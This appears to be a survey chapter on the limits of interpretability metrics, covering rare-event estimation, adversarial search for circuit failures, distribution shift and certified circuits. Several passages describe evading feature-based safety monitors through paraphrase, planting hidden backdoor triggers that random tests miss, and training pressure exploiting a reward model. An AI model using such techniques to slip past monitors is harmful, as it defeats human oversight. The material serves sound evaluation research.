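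Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same benchmark. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

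Parulekar and Liu propose reaching the rare event in stages. An event with a probability of one in a billion could be reached in nine stages, with one in ten cases passing each. Their program starts with a population of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies, and repeats until the token appears. It then multiplies the shares that survived each stage to estimate the token's probability. Its estimates were less biased than those from activation extrapolation, but the errors varied more from token to token. If an underestimate is much worse than an overestimate, as it may be in a safety check, activation extrapolation can still be the better choice because it tends to overestimate.

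The staged method samples from a distribution fitted to the model's activations, and some of the activations it samples may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu say that the method does not certify safety. Both papers also use models with at most four layers and inputs whose tokens are independent of one another, unlike the tokens in real sentences.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), study rare outputs rather than rare inputs. A language model that samples its words can give a harmless answer to the same question thousands of times and then a harmful one. They alter the model's activations to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and reweight them to match the original model's probabilities. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of a harmful answer of around one in 10,000. At that rate,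 500 answers from the original model would include no harmful ones 95 percent of the time.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

A developer may care less about the average question than about the worst one among millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict it from a much smaller test. For each test question, they measure the probability $p$ that the model responds with a certain unwanted behaviour. Even when the behaviour never appears in the test, some questions come closer to producing it than others. They convert $p$ to a score,

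$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

and assume that, for the most dangerous questions, the score grows in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. The theory of extreme values, which statisticians developed for the largest members of a sample, gives some reason to expect this. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

In practice, the assumption means that $-\log p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 questions typically has $p = 10^{-4}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $p = 10^{-3}$. The exponent has gone from 4 to 3, so it should shrink by another quarter at each further step:

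| Number of questions | Exponent | Probability for the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, among other behaviours. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried for this kind of forecast, it was that close 72 percent of the time. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

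The forecasts depend heavily on which ten questions come out highest, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. The longest extrapolation covered a factor of about a thousand. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which extrapolates from settings that make a failure more common, has the same difficulty. Its error bands widen with the distance of the extrapolation, but they don't account for the possibility that the line bends. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make the extrapolation easier by training agents so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of their worst case in use.

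Applying this to interchange interventions would require more than a record of which swaps failed. A natural choice would be to record the probability that the network assigns to a wrong output after each swap, since a near failure suggests that similar swaps may fail. The forecast would still require the later pairs to come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues make that assumption for their questions, and they note that it may not hold when adversaries adapt their questions to the model.

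## What does the score say about inputs an adversary chooses?

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measured on a sample gives almost no information about inputs that an adversary chooses, because an adversary does not draw from the test distribution. Someone who wants an explanation to fail only has to find one input on which it fails, however improbable that input was in the test.

Suppose a network takes strings of twelve digits, so there are $10^{12}$ possible inputs. Its explanation is wrong about one of them, every swap involving that string fails, and all other swaps succeed. The string can be the base or the source, so the expected score is

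$$\mathrm{IIA} \approx 1 - \frac{2}{10^{12}} = 99.9999999998 \text{ percent}.$$

A test of a million random pairs has about a two-in-a-million chance of including the string. But the network does not follow its explanation on every input, and anyone who knows the string can show this on the first try.

An attacker who trained the network may know the string because they planted it. Others have to search for it. Trying strings in random order takes 500 billion attempts on average, or just under six days at a million a second. The search can be much shorter if the attacker can see near misses and improve them one digit at a time. If the trigger is hidden behind a cryptographic function such as SHA-256, there are no near misses to follow. The IIA is the same in all these cases.

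An outside attacker can usually control only the text a network receives and can't swap its activations. The pairs most directly relevant to such an attack are therefore those that use the same input as both base and source. The swap changes nothing on these pairs, so the test only checks whether the network and the high-level model give the same answer. Failures on other swaps matter when people rely on the explanation to edit the network or monitor its activations.

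### The worst pairs for three published circuits

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, seem to have been the first to look systematically for inputs on which published circuits fail. They tested one circuit for the recipient task, one for the Python documentation task, and one for completing sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where the next two digits should be higher than 94.

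Their method runs the network on a clean prompt but gives every connection outside the circuit the value it has on a second, "corrupted" prompt. This is a kind of interchange intervention. If the circuit contains everything that matters for the task, the output should stay the same.

For each task, they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, which makes a million pairs. They compared the probabilities that the full network $M$ and the circuit $C$ give to each possible next token $t$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

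$$D(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_t M(t)\,\ln\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the network and the circuit give identical probabilities. If the network were certain of one word, a divergence of $d$ would mean that the circuit gives that word a probability of $e^{-d}$. That is 0.6 percent for a divergence of 5.15, and less than one in two million for a divergence of 14.64.

| Task | Mean, any pair | Maximum, any pair | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
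|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The last two columns come from a milder test, in which the corrupted prompts mention the same place and object as the clean prompt. Earlier researchers had used such prompts to find and test the recipient circuit. With this restriction, the mean divergence falls to about a ninth of its former value, but the maximum falls by only 40 percent, so the worst failure is now 15 times the mean instead of about three times.

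Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the unrestricted test is fair because the published explanation gives the place and the object no part in choosing the name. If the explanation is right, replacing them should do no harm, even if nobody designed the circuit for such replacements. The corrupted prompts also follow the same template as the clean ones, so they aren't unusual inputs.

In the worst pair for this task, Sean gives a basketball to someone after going to a house with Tiffany. The network's first choice is "Tiffany". The circuit's first choice is "them", and its third is "Daniel", a name from the corrupted prompt. Six of the ten worst pairs have a kiss or a necklace in the clean prompt, and the other four have a basketball. When the researchers grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit did especially badly on romantic objects. They suggest that parts of the network outside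 the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active in romantic ones, but they did not test this. Zhang and colleagues later found that the object affects which name GPT-2 Small predicts, which fits the idea that the circuit leaves something out.

These prompts were common. The dataset has eight equally likely objects, so a quarter of the clean prompts involve a kiss or a necklace. An adversary could have found the weakness by trying a few dozen ordinary sentences.

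For the documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs share the same corrupted prompt, whose function has an argument called "file". In most of these pairs, the circuit predicts "file", which isn't an argument in the clean prompt. The researchers looked for a general pattern in this circuit's failures but couldn't confirm one.

The circuit for years held up much better. Its first choice matched the network's even in its ten worst pairs. The largest divergences occur when the clean year ends in a number like 94, which allows only five answers, and the corrupted year ends in 01, which allows nearly all of them. One could have predicted this from the task. A measure that only compares first choices, as IIA usually does, would count all ten pairs as successes, so the worst case also depends on what counts as a failure.

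### Why a percentile is not a maximum

The largest divergence in a sample can be lower than the true maximum but never higher. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also give an upper bound, but on a percentile rather than the maximum. If the 99th percentile of the divergence is at most 10, no more than 1 percent of pairs diverge by more than 10.

To get such a bound, one draws independent pairs, sorts them by divergence, and reads off a value slightly beyond the 99 percent mark. In one row of their sample-size table, the safety margin is half a percentage point, the required confidence is 95 percent, and the answer is 1,049 pairs. Since 99.5 percent of 1,049 is 1,043.8, the bound is the 1,044th smallest divergence, which is also the sixth largest. It can be too low only if five or fewer of the draws came from the worst 1 percent of all pairs. On average, between ten and eleven will, and the probability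 of five or fewer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{1049}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{1049-k} \approx 0.05.$$

The calculation uses the exact binomial formula and does not depend on the shape of the distribution. Hoeffding's inequality would have required 59,915 pairs for the same guarantee.

The million pairs in the main experiment are not independent, because they reuse the same thousand prompts of each kind. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 independent pairs, which gives 93 percent confidence with the same margin. For the recipient task, we can then be fairly sure that at most one pair in a hundred diverges by more than about 10.8.

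The 99th percentile places no limit on how bad the worst 1 percent of pairs can be. Among $10^{12}$ equally likely strings, the worst 1 percent are ten billion strings, and an adversary can use any of them. Using a higher percentile soon becomes pointless, because a tester would need about three trillion random draws to have a 95 percent chance of drawing one particular string, three times as many as it takes to try every string once. A proof can cover inputs without listing them. For example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes circuits certified over whole continuous regions of inputs.

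### Searching for counterexamples

A tester can also search for failures as an adversary would. One failure refutes a claim that covers every input, so this search doesn't need reweighting, unlike the failure-seeking samplers that Asiaee tried.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used such a search on a language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its weight matrices into 38,912 simple pieces, of which about 10,000 are ever important. For each token of text, a second network predicts which pieces the model needs, and on average it selects 205. The explanation claims that all the other pieces can be weakened or removed, in any combination, without much change in the output:

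$$\forall r: \quad f(x \mid \text{weights altered by } r) \approx f(x \mid \text{original weights}),$$

where $r$ specifies how much of each supposedly unneeded piece remains.

With random alterations the claim looks reasonable, since the model's prediction loss rises only from 2.71 to 2.84. Bushnaq and colleagues then used gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the alterations in the direction that makes the output worse. They measured the divergence from the original model after different numbers of steps:

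| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A worst case found by search is meaningful only alongside the search method and the number of steps it took. If they had stopped after 20 steps, they could have described the explanation as fairly robust. After 320 steps, they had found a combination of supposedly unneeded pieces that wrecks the output when altered. They also call their search method relatively primitive, so a better one might find such a combination in fewer steps.

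Other researchers have searched for inputs on which the labels for a network's features fail. A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features, and people label each feature by the texts that activate it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that are much more active on reasoning than on other text, a difference that earlier researchers had taken as evidence that these features represent reasoning. They selected the 100 strongest candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

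The researchers first inserted a few of the words most associated with a feature into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, this activated between 45 and 90 percent of the candidate features. The criterion was lenient, because the researchers used the most effective of several ways of inserting the words and counted even a small average rise in activation. For the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples, both text without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the features met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

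That definition is strict. A feature that responds to "wait" may still be a decent indicator of reasoning in ordinary text, where the word and reasoning often occur together. The counterexamples refute the stronger claim that the feature responds to reasoning itself, and an attacker can use them to choose which words to add or avoid.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used paraphrases to attack features from five model families. The mildest attack replaces one word with a synonym, and the strongest has a language model rewrite the sentence. They compared the 20 most active features before and after each attack. In the layer where GPT-2's sparse autoencoder had the smallest overlap, about eight or nine of the 20 remained after a single synonym and about two after a full rewrite. The most stable auxiliary network they tested, also for GPT-2, kept about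 16 or 17 after a synonym and 11 after a rewrite.

An attack finds one bad input but can't rule out a worse one, so the true overlap under the worst paraphrase may be smaller than these figures. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that current sparse autoencoders are too easy to manipulate for reliable monitoring.

### Wrong explanations and bad behaviour

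A successful attack on a network doesn't necessarily count against the explanation, because the network may have failed exactly as the explanation predicts. For example, the circuit for naming the recipient detects which name occurs twice and suppresses it, leaving the other name as the answer. In "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", it suppresses "Courtney". If this account is right, an extra sentence that repeats Sara's name should make the network more likely to answer wrongly.

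With an extra sentence of this kind, GPT-2 Small gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on ordinary prompts. If the extra sentence repeats the giver's name instead, the rate is 0.4 percent. The attack is simple enough that someone could have found it without knowing the circuit, and the details of how it works remain unclear. Still, the explanation helps to predict this failure. A high-level model that matched the network on every swap would make the same mistake, so a perfect match would not prevent it.

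In the opposite case, the network does nothing unusual but the explanation misdescribes it, so an attacker can deceive an auditor without having to change what the model does. Ladner and Althoff describe a safety auditor who reads a model's active features to decide whether to block a request. The original request activates features about cultivating a pathogen, and the auditor blocks it. A slight paraphrase has the same meaning, but its most active features are about workplace culture, so the auditor lets it through.

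It can be hard to tell whether instability comes from the explanation or from the network. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction on 21 percent of the mildest paraphrases. A faithful explanation should change when the network does, so some of the instability they measured may come from the network. Stability doesn't prove faithfulness either, because a set of features that always indicated "safe" would stay the same under every paraphrase but be useless to the auditor.

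Both failures can happen at once. The circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested give the right name on most of the prompts that GPT-2 Small gets wrong. Anyone relying on those circuits would expect the model to behave correctly on the inputs an attacker would look for.

### When typical behaviour is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their explanation to withstand attack, but they argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. A network can contain many more small mechanisms than it uses on any one input, and the unused ones each add a little noise, which mostly cancels out. Suppose 10,000 unused mechanisms each randomly add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity. Their total typically has a magnitude of about 1. An adversary who removes only the negative ones leaves a total of about 50, which could easily change the output. It would be odd to conclude from this that all 10,000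 mechanisms belong in the explanation.

Their search therefore has to use the same alterations for all 128 texts in a batch. This makes it harder to exploit a coincidence in one text and directs the search towards flaws that affect many texts. Bushnaq and colleagues admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is needed. They suggest asking which alterations people will actually make, and on which inputs.

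By that standard, an explanation of typical behaviour is good enough for many purposes. A researcher can use it to learn how a network usually performs a task, and a developer can use it to trace a common error or guide an edit. If a developer removes the parts that a model needs for biology, that choice of parts is very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated input. Even if it did, the model would behave strangely only on that input.

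The argument holds only if nobody has a reason to look for the exceptions. If the developer removes biology knowledge from a model to keep dangerous information from people who want it, those people will choose the inputs and look for the exceptions. The same applies to a monitor that screens requests by reading the model's features.

An optimiser can act as the adversary without anyone intending harm, because it makes many attempts and keeps what succeeds. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate about a reward model, a network that scores another system's behaviour during training. Suppose researchers edit this model to reflect human values better, relying on an explanation that holds for typical inputs. Training then pushes the other system towards whatever scores highest, and it may end up in a region where the edit doesn't work.

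## What does the score say when the inputs change?

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measured on one distribution of inputs bounds the IIA on another only if we know how much more likely the failing pairs of inputs have become. It gives no bound for inputs that could never have appeared in the test. Inputs can change in these ways without an adversary, because users write different prompts from researchers, and people who adopt a model for one job soon use it for others.

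### Two bounds

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of swaps that fail when the pairs follow the test distribution $P$, and let $\varepsilon'$ be the share that fail under a new distribution $Q$. The network, the explanation and the alignment stay the same, so the same pairs fail as before, and only their probabilities change. Two bounds follow:

$$\varepsilon' \le \varepsilon \cdot \max_{z} \frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}, \qquad\qquad \varepsilon' \le \varepsilon + d(P, Q), \quad d(P,Q) = \max_{A} |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

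Here $z$ is a pair of inputs and $A$ is any set of pairs. The first bound holds because the probability of each failing pair can grow by at most the maximum factor. In the second bound, $d$ is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. Taking $A$ to be the set of failing pairs gives this bound.

Suppose a group makes up 0.1 percent of the test inputs, and every swap that involves it fails. The IIA is $0.999^2$, or about 99.8 percent. If the group grows to 10 percent of inputs, the IIA falls to $0.9^2$, or 81 percent. The table also includes a milder case, in which the sources still come from the old distribution.

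| | Only the bases change | Bases and sources both change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 100 | 10,000 |
| Actual failure rate | 10.1% | 19.0% |
| Limit from the ratio | 20.0% | None (above 100%) |
| Limit from total variation | 10.1% | 19.0% |

Each input from the group becomes 100 times as likely, so a pair of them becomes 10,000 times as likely. The ratio bound multiplies the probability of every failing pair by 10,000, although only one failing pair in 2,000 has both inputs in the group. Total variation gives almost exactly the right answer here because the pairs that became more likely are the ones that fail.

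In other cases the ratio bound is much tighter. If the new data leave out a third of the old inputs, each remaining input becomes 1.5 times as likely, and each pair of them 2.25 times as likely. An IIA of 99 percent can then fall to 97.75 percent at worst. The total variation distance between the old and new pairs is 5/9, so the bound based on that distance would allow a fall to 43 percent.

After 1,000 swaps without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.3 percent, and a hundredfold ratio would raise that to 30 percent. The distance between the distributions is also hard to measure. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey that covers similar bounds for classifiers, warns that total variation tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from finite samples. For example, two samples of 1,000 long prompts each may have no prompt in common even if they come from the same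 source, so counting shared prompts would suggest that their distributions don't overlap.

Neither bound helps with inputs that had probability zero in the test. Their probability ratio is infinite, and the total variation bound holds even if every swap that involves them fails. Interpretability tests usually have this problem, because researchers generate most test prompts from a few templates, and prompts that don't fit a template can't appear. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) mentions a bound that allows such inputs, but it assumes that errors are rare wherever the old data are uninformative. When we test an explanation of a network, we are trying to find out whether that assumption is true.

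If a complete check of a finite set finds no failures, IIA stays at 100 percent however the probabilities within that set change, because changing them doesn't create failures. A refinement proof likewise holds for every execution that satisfies its assumptions, however often each one occurs. An abstraction that is exact on the set can still be wrong outside it.

### Two inputs that always agree

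Consider a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1. It copies the first input to a hidden number $h$ and then copies $h$ to the output. It never uses the second input. In all the available data the two inputs are equal, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur.

Now take an explanation that names the wrong cause. According to it, the network copies the *second* input to an intermediate variable and from there to the output. The alignment places this variable at $h$. With two bases and two sources, there are four possible swaps. After each one, the network outputs the source's first input, while the explanation predicts the source's second input. These are always equal, so all four swaps succeed, and the abstraction is exact on this data. It fails once the inputs differ:

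| Input | Explanation's prediction | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

If all four inputs become equally common, the explanation is wrong about half of the network's ordinary outputs. The IIA over all 16 pairs also falls to 50 percent, because every swap with an unequal source fails. Changing only the second input would have exposed the mistake, but that requires running the network on (0, 1) or (1, 0), which the data do not contain. Larger test sets can contain similar coincidences. If every question about a French city is also written in French, a test may not show whether the network relies on the city's country or the question's language.

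People study a network's mechanism partly to predict what it will do on inputs they haven't considered. For example, someone who discovers that a network adds its two inputs can predict its answer for numbers nobody has tried. The explanation's agreement with the network on every input under consideration is therefore only a partial defense of it.

Another defence is that no finite set of data could rule out such surprises. For any explanation that holds on $n$ inputs, numbered 1 to $n$, one can build a network that ignores the input's number up to $n$ but adds 1 to its results from $n + 1$ onwards. This network fits the explanation on the first $n$ inputs and departs from it on the next one. Any method of finding causes therefore needs assumptions about unseen inputs, and it would be useful to know which assumptions justify the methods that interpretability researchers use.

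This is a good answer to anyone who expects a causal abstraction to guarantee something about new inputs, but it leaves part of the difficulty unresolved. The explanation is wrong about the cause even for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the failure on (1, 0) only reveals that mistake.

A more practical proposal is to attach a condition to the explanation, in this case "the two inputs are equal". Explanations of typical behaviour would remain legitimate, and a user could check the condition before relying on one. When the condition holds, every prediction about the output is correct. But the second input still isn't the cause, so disconnecting it would not stop the network from responding. The condition is therefore enough for predicting outputs but not for editing the network. Such a condition is also much harder to state for a language model, since nobody can list everything that happened to stay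 constant in a set of prompts.

### Explanations on unfamiliar inputs

Some explanations do carry over to inputs that had probability zero. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied how common the words in a prompt were but kept the task the same. Each prompt has five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten distractor words, and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. They tested five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models.

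They copied activations from the end of one prompt to the end of another whose words had a different frequency, and checked whether the model gave the source prompt's sixth word. In the four larger models, the IIA was at least 94 percent for every combination of frequencies. On average, swaps across frequencies scored within 0.4 percentage points of swaps between prompts of the same frequency. The frequency groups had no words in common, so the total variation distance was at its maximum, and the bound would have allowed the IIA to fall to zero.

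These scores come from the layer where swaps worked best. In three of the four models, that layer was near the end of the network, where the activations may contain little more than the finished answer. The scores are therefore weaker evidence about how those models compute the answer.

Circuits transferred less evenly between common and rare words. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words gave the right answer on 92.1 percent of prompts with more common words, while circuits found with more common words did so on only 71.7 percent of prompts with rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of what the others needed. On a grammar task, however, circuits found with more common words transferred better in four of the five models, so rarer words aren't reliably the safer choice for finding a circuit.

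They also checked whether their methods would detect a real change of mechanism. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule is to copy a token from the prompt, and the other is to give a memorised answer. Six networks had learned the two rules in separate components. In these networks, circuits found for one rule were right 99.9 percent of the time on that rule but only 57.7 percent of the time on the other. Choosing at random between the two rules' answers would be right 50 percent of the time.

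How different inputs look is a poor guide to whether an explanation will carry over. The explanation fails in this experiment even though two prompts can be identical except for the first token, but it held in the frequency experiment, where every word could be different.

### Repeating the swaps on new inputs

Researchers can also use swaps to check whether a model still uses a mechanism on an unfamiliar prompt. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to predict whether a model's answer to such a prompt will be correct. Its most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts with a high-level model and an alignment found on ordinary prompts. It copies the aligned activations from the new prompt (the source) into several ordinary prompts that the model answered correctly (the bases), then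 measures how reliably the outputs match the high-level model's predictions. If many of these swaps fail, the model probably isn't computing the variable as it usually does, and its answer to the new prompt is more likely to be wrong.

The tests used Llama 3 8B Instruct on five tasks, each changed in two ways. The changes included typing errors, a different currency, names from another language and irrelevant additions. All of them lowered the model's accuracy. On the recipient task, rephrasing the prompts lowered accuracy from 98 to 71 percent.

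Huang and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50 percent. In one task, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two limits. A classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's activations scored 95.5 percent on ordinary prompts but 62.7 percent after the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation fell from 90.7 to 85.6 percent. It was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and on average it scored 13.84 percent higher than earlier methods.

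This supports the idea that the parts of a network that produce its answers are more stable than other patterns in its activations. Alignments with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions of correctness, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100 percent. Some alignments in early layers had a high IIA and still predicted poorly on changed inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes the variables in those layers whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. If so, knowing that one alignment has an IIA of 95 percent and another 99 percent may not help much in predicting which will be more useful on new inputs.

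These predictions came from new swaps on the new prompts, not from the old IIA alone, and the swaps take several extra runs of the model for each prompt. All ten changes also left the task the same, so the results don't cover cases where the model has to do a new task.

### Preparing for a shift in advance

If nobody can test the new inputs beforehand, one option is to choose an abstraction that works for many distributions. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) learn a map from a detailed causal model to a simpler one by minimising the worst error over every distribution within a chosen *Wasserstein distance* of the data. This distance depends on how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. By this measure, a temperature of 20.1 degrees that never occurred in the data is close to one of 20.0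 that did, whereas the probability ratio and total variation would treat 20.1 as entirely new.

With a linear map $T$, a small shift can only do limited damage. Let $z$ be the size of the mismatch between the two models on the original data. If the detailed model's data shift by at most $r_\ell$ and the simpler model's by at most $r_h$, then for a single intervention

$$\text{worst squared error} \;\le\; \big(z + r_\ell \|T\| + r_h\big)^2,$$

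where $\|T\|$ is the most by which the map can magnify a shift. With $z = 1$, $r_\ell = 0.5$, $\|T\| = 2$ and $r_h = 0.5$, the squared error can grow from 1 to at most 6.25. This is a guarantee about values that never occurred in the data, provided they are close to values that did.

It doesn't directly guarantee anything about IIA, which counts outputs as right or wrong. In the original "and" network, an arbitrarily small shift could change the outputs of the four swaps that ended in a tie.

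The guarantee also holds only if the chosen distance is large enough. Felekis and colleagues give a formula for the distance that should cover the true distribution behind a sample. With more than two variables, halving that distance takes $2^d$ times as much data, where $d$ is the number of variables in the larger model. That is 64 times as much for six variables, and it would be $2^{4096}$ times as much for one of Llama's activation vectors, which has 4,096 entries.

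To test the method, they added random noise to every test sample and compared the resulting errors:

| Method | Battery manufacturing | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for a shift | 320.2 | 22,200.7 |
| Distance from the formula | 297.2 | 215.0 |
| Distance that gave the best result | 268.4 | 48.2 |

The improvement on the manufacturing data is small compared with the standard deviations, which were all around 150. The improvement on the images of digits is much larger, although another method with no such protection also reached 470.7. The unprotected version did slightly better on undisturbed data from two linear simulations. The experiments assume that the causal graphs and the correspondence between interventions are known, and none of them involves the activations of a language model.

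### What a certified circuit guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) protects the search for a circuit against changes in the examples used to find it, which is a different kind of change from the one a user might expect. The method runs the search 1,000 times, each time on the examples that remain after some are deleted at random. The certified circuit contains only the components selected in nearly every run. With 99.9 percent confidence, the method would select the same components if someone added, removed or replaced up to $r$ examples.

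For circuits in image classifiers, $r$ was 1 in the main experiments, with 50 images per class. For language tasks, it was between 8 and 59, with 100 training prompts. The theorem covers which components the method selects, but not what the circuit will do with any new image.

Anani and colleagues found circuits for individual classes in ResNet-101, an image-recognition network, and separately tested them on blurred images, objects in unusual surroundings, objects outside the network's list of categories, and natural photographs that other researchers had collected because classifiers get them wrong. On this last set, the certified circuits were right 94 percent of the time, the uncertified ones 60 percent, and the full network 7 percent.

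The circuit is right on 94 percent of the photographs and the network on 7 percent, so they can give the same answer on at most 13 percent (7 percent where both are right and 6 percent where both are wrong). The circuit may be useful as a classifier, but it is a poor account of how the network handles these photographs. The test was also lenient because it used each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would get a perfect score.

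The same difficulty appears on a smaller scale in a language task. With distracting clauses added to a harder version of the recipient task, GPT-2 Small answered 79 percent of prompts correctly, the uncertified circuit 85 percent and the certified circuit 91 percent.

### Shifts caused by the swaps themselves

An interchange intervention can put a network in a hidden state that no input produces, so the hidden states can shift even when the inputs stay the same. Suppose a network's two hidden values always lie within a circle of radius $r$ around zero. One input gives $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. Combining the first value from the first input with the second value from the second input gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from zero and so outside the circle.

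*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that enough swaps of individual coordinates will produce some activations outside the natural range, unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The paper also measures unnatural activations with three common methods, including learned interchange interventions on a language model.

Many of these departures are harmless. Later layers may not use the part of the activations that changed, or they may depend only on whether a number is positive. The danger is that a swap may activate part of the network that is inactive in ordinary runs.

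The paper constructs a small network in which this happens. Four hidden numbers feed three units, and the network outputs "A" if any unit is active. The third unit is active only when the first two numbers add up to more than the last two. It is never active on the natural activations, which are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B.

A researcher now tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The activation (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Its first two numbers add up to 1 and its last two to 0.5, so the third unit becomes active while the other two stay inactive. The network outputs "A", as predicted, but through a unit that no natural A activation turns on. An interchange intervention can activate the same unit. Copying the first number of (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1, 0) gives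 (1, 1, 1, 0), and the network again outputs "A".

The effect can also stay hidden until something else changes. An extended version of the network has another possible answer, "C", and a number that represents the context. After the intervention, the network answers "A" when the context number is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. In ordinary runs, a context number below 1 never leads to "C". A test of the intervention would therefore pass with the context fixed at 0.5 but fail at 0.9. IIA can fall in a new context even if the network's ordinary behaviour there is unchanged.

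A failed swap is ambiguous for the same reason. The failures in the "and" network are evidence against the claim that each hidden number stands for one input wherever it appears, but not against a claim about what the network outputs when nothing is swapped.

To keep swaps closer to natural states, the researchers added a term to the alignment's training that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural activations with the same high-level variable values. In a small artificial network, training with this term alone gave an IIA of 99.9 percent, compared with 99.7 percent for ordinary training, and reduced the Wasserstein distance between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007. The new alignments also had a higher IIA than the ordinary ones on a group of classes left out of training. In a language model, adding a small amount of the term to ordinary training reduced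 the distance without lowering the IIA.

The term suppresses both harmless and harmful departures, and the researchers have no reliable way to tell them apart. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations from their natural range and repeating the intervention in different contexts, although trying every context is infeasible.

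## How far can claims about every input be proved for neural networks?

Researchers have proved claims about every input for networks that perform small, finite tasks. For somewhat larger image networks, the proofs cover every input in small regions around a few chosen images. One project has outlined a proof about a language model with 33 million parameters, but the error terms are still too large to guarantee anything about the model as a whole.

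### Checking every case

The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 small transformers, each trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible input sequences. Gross told Daniel Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that running them all takes a minute or a minute and a half. The transformers were right on an average of 99.92 percent of sequences, with no margin of error.

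Four numbers was the longest sequence for which the researchers could feasibly do this. The work grows quickly with longer sequences, and even more quickly if the claim is about interchange interventions:

| What one has to run | Number of cases | Time at 16.8 million cases a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence of four numbers | $1.7 \times 10^{7}$ | 1 minute |
| Every swap of one variable | $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ | 32 years |
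| Every swap of two variables from separate sources | $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ | 535 million years |
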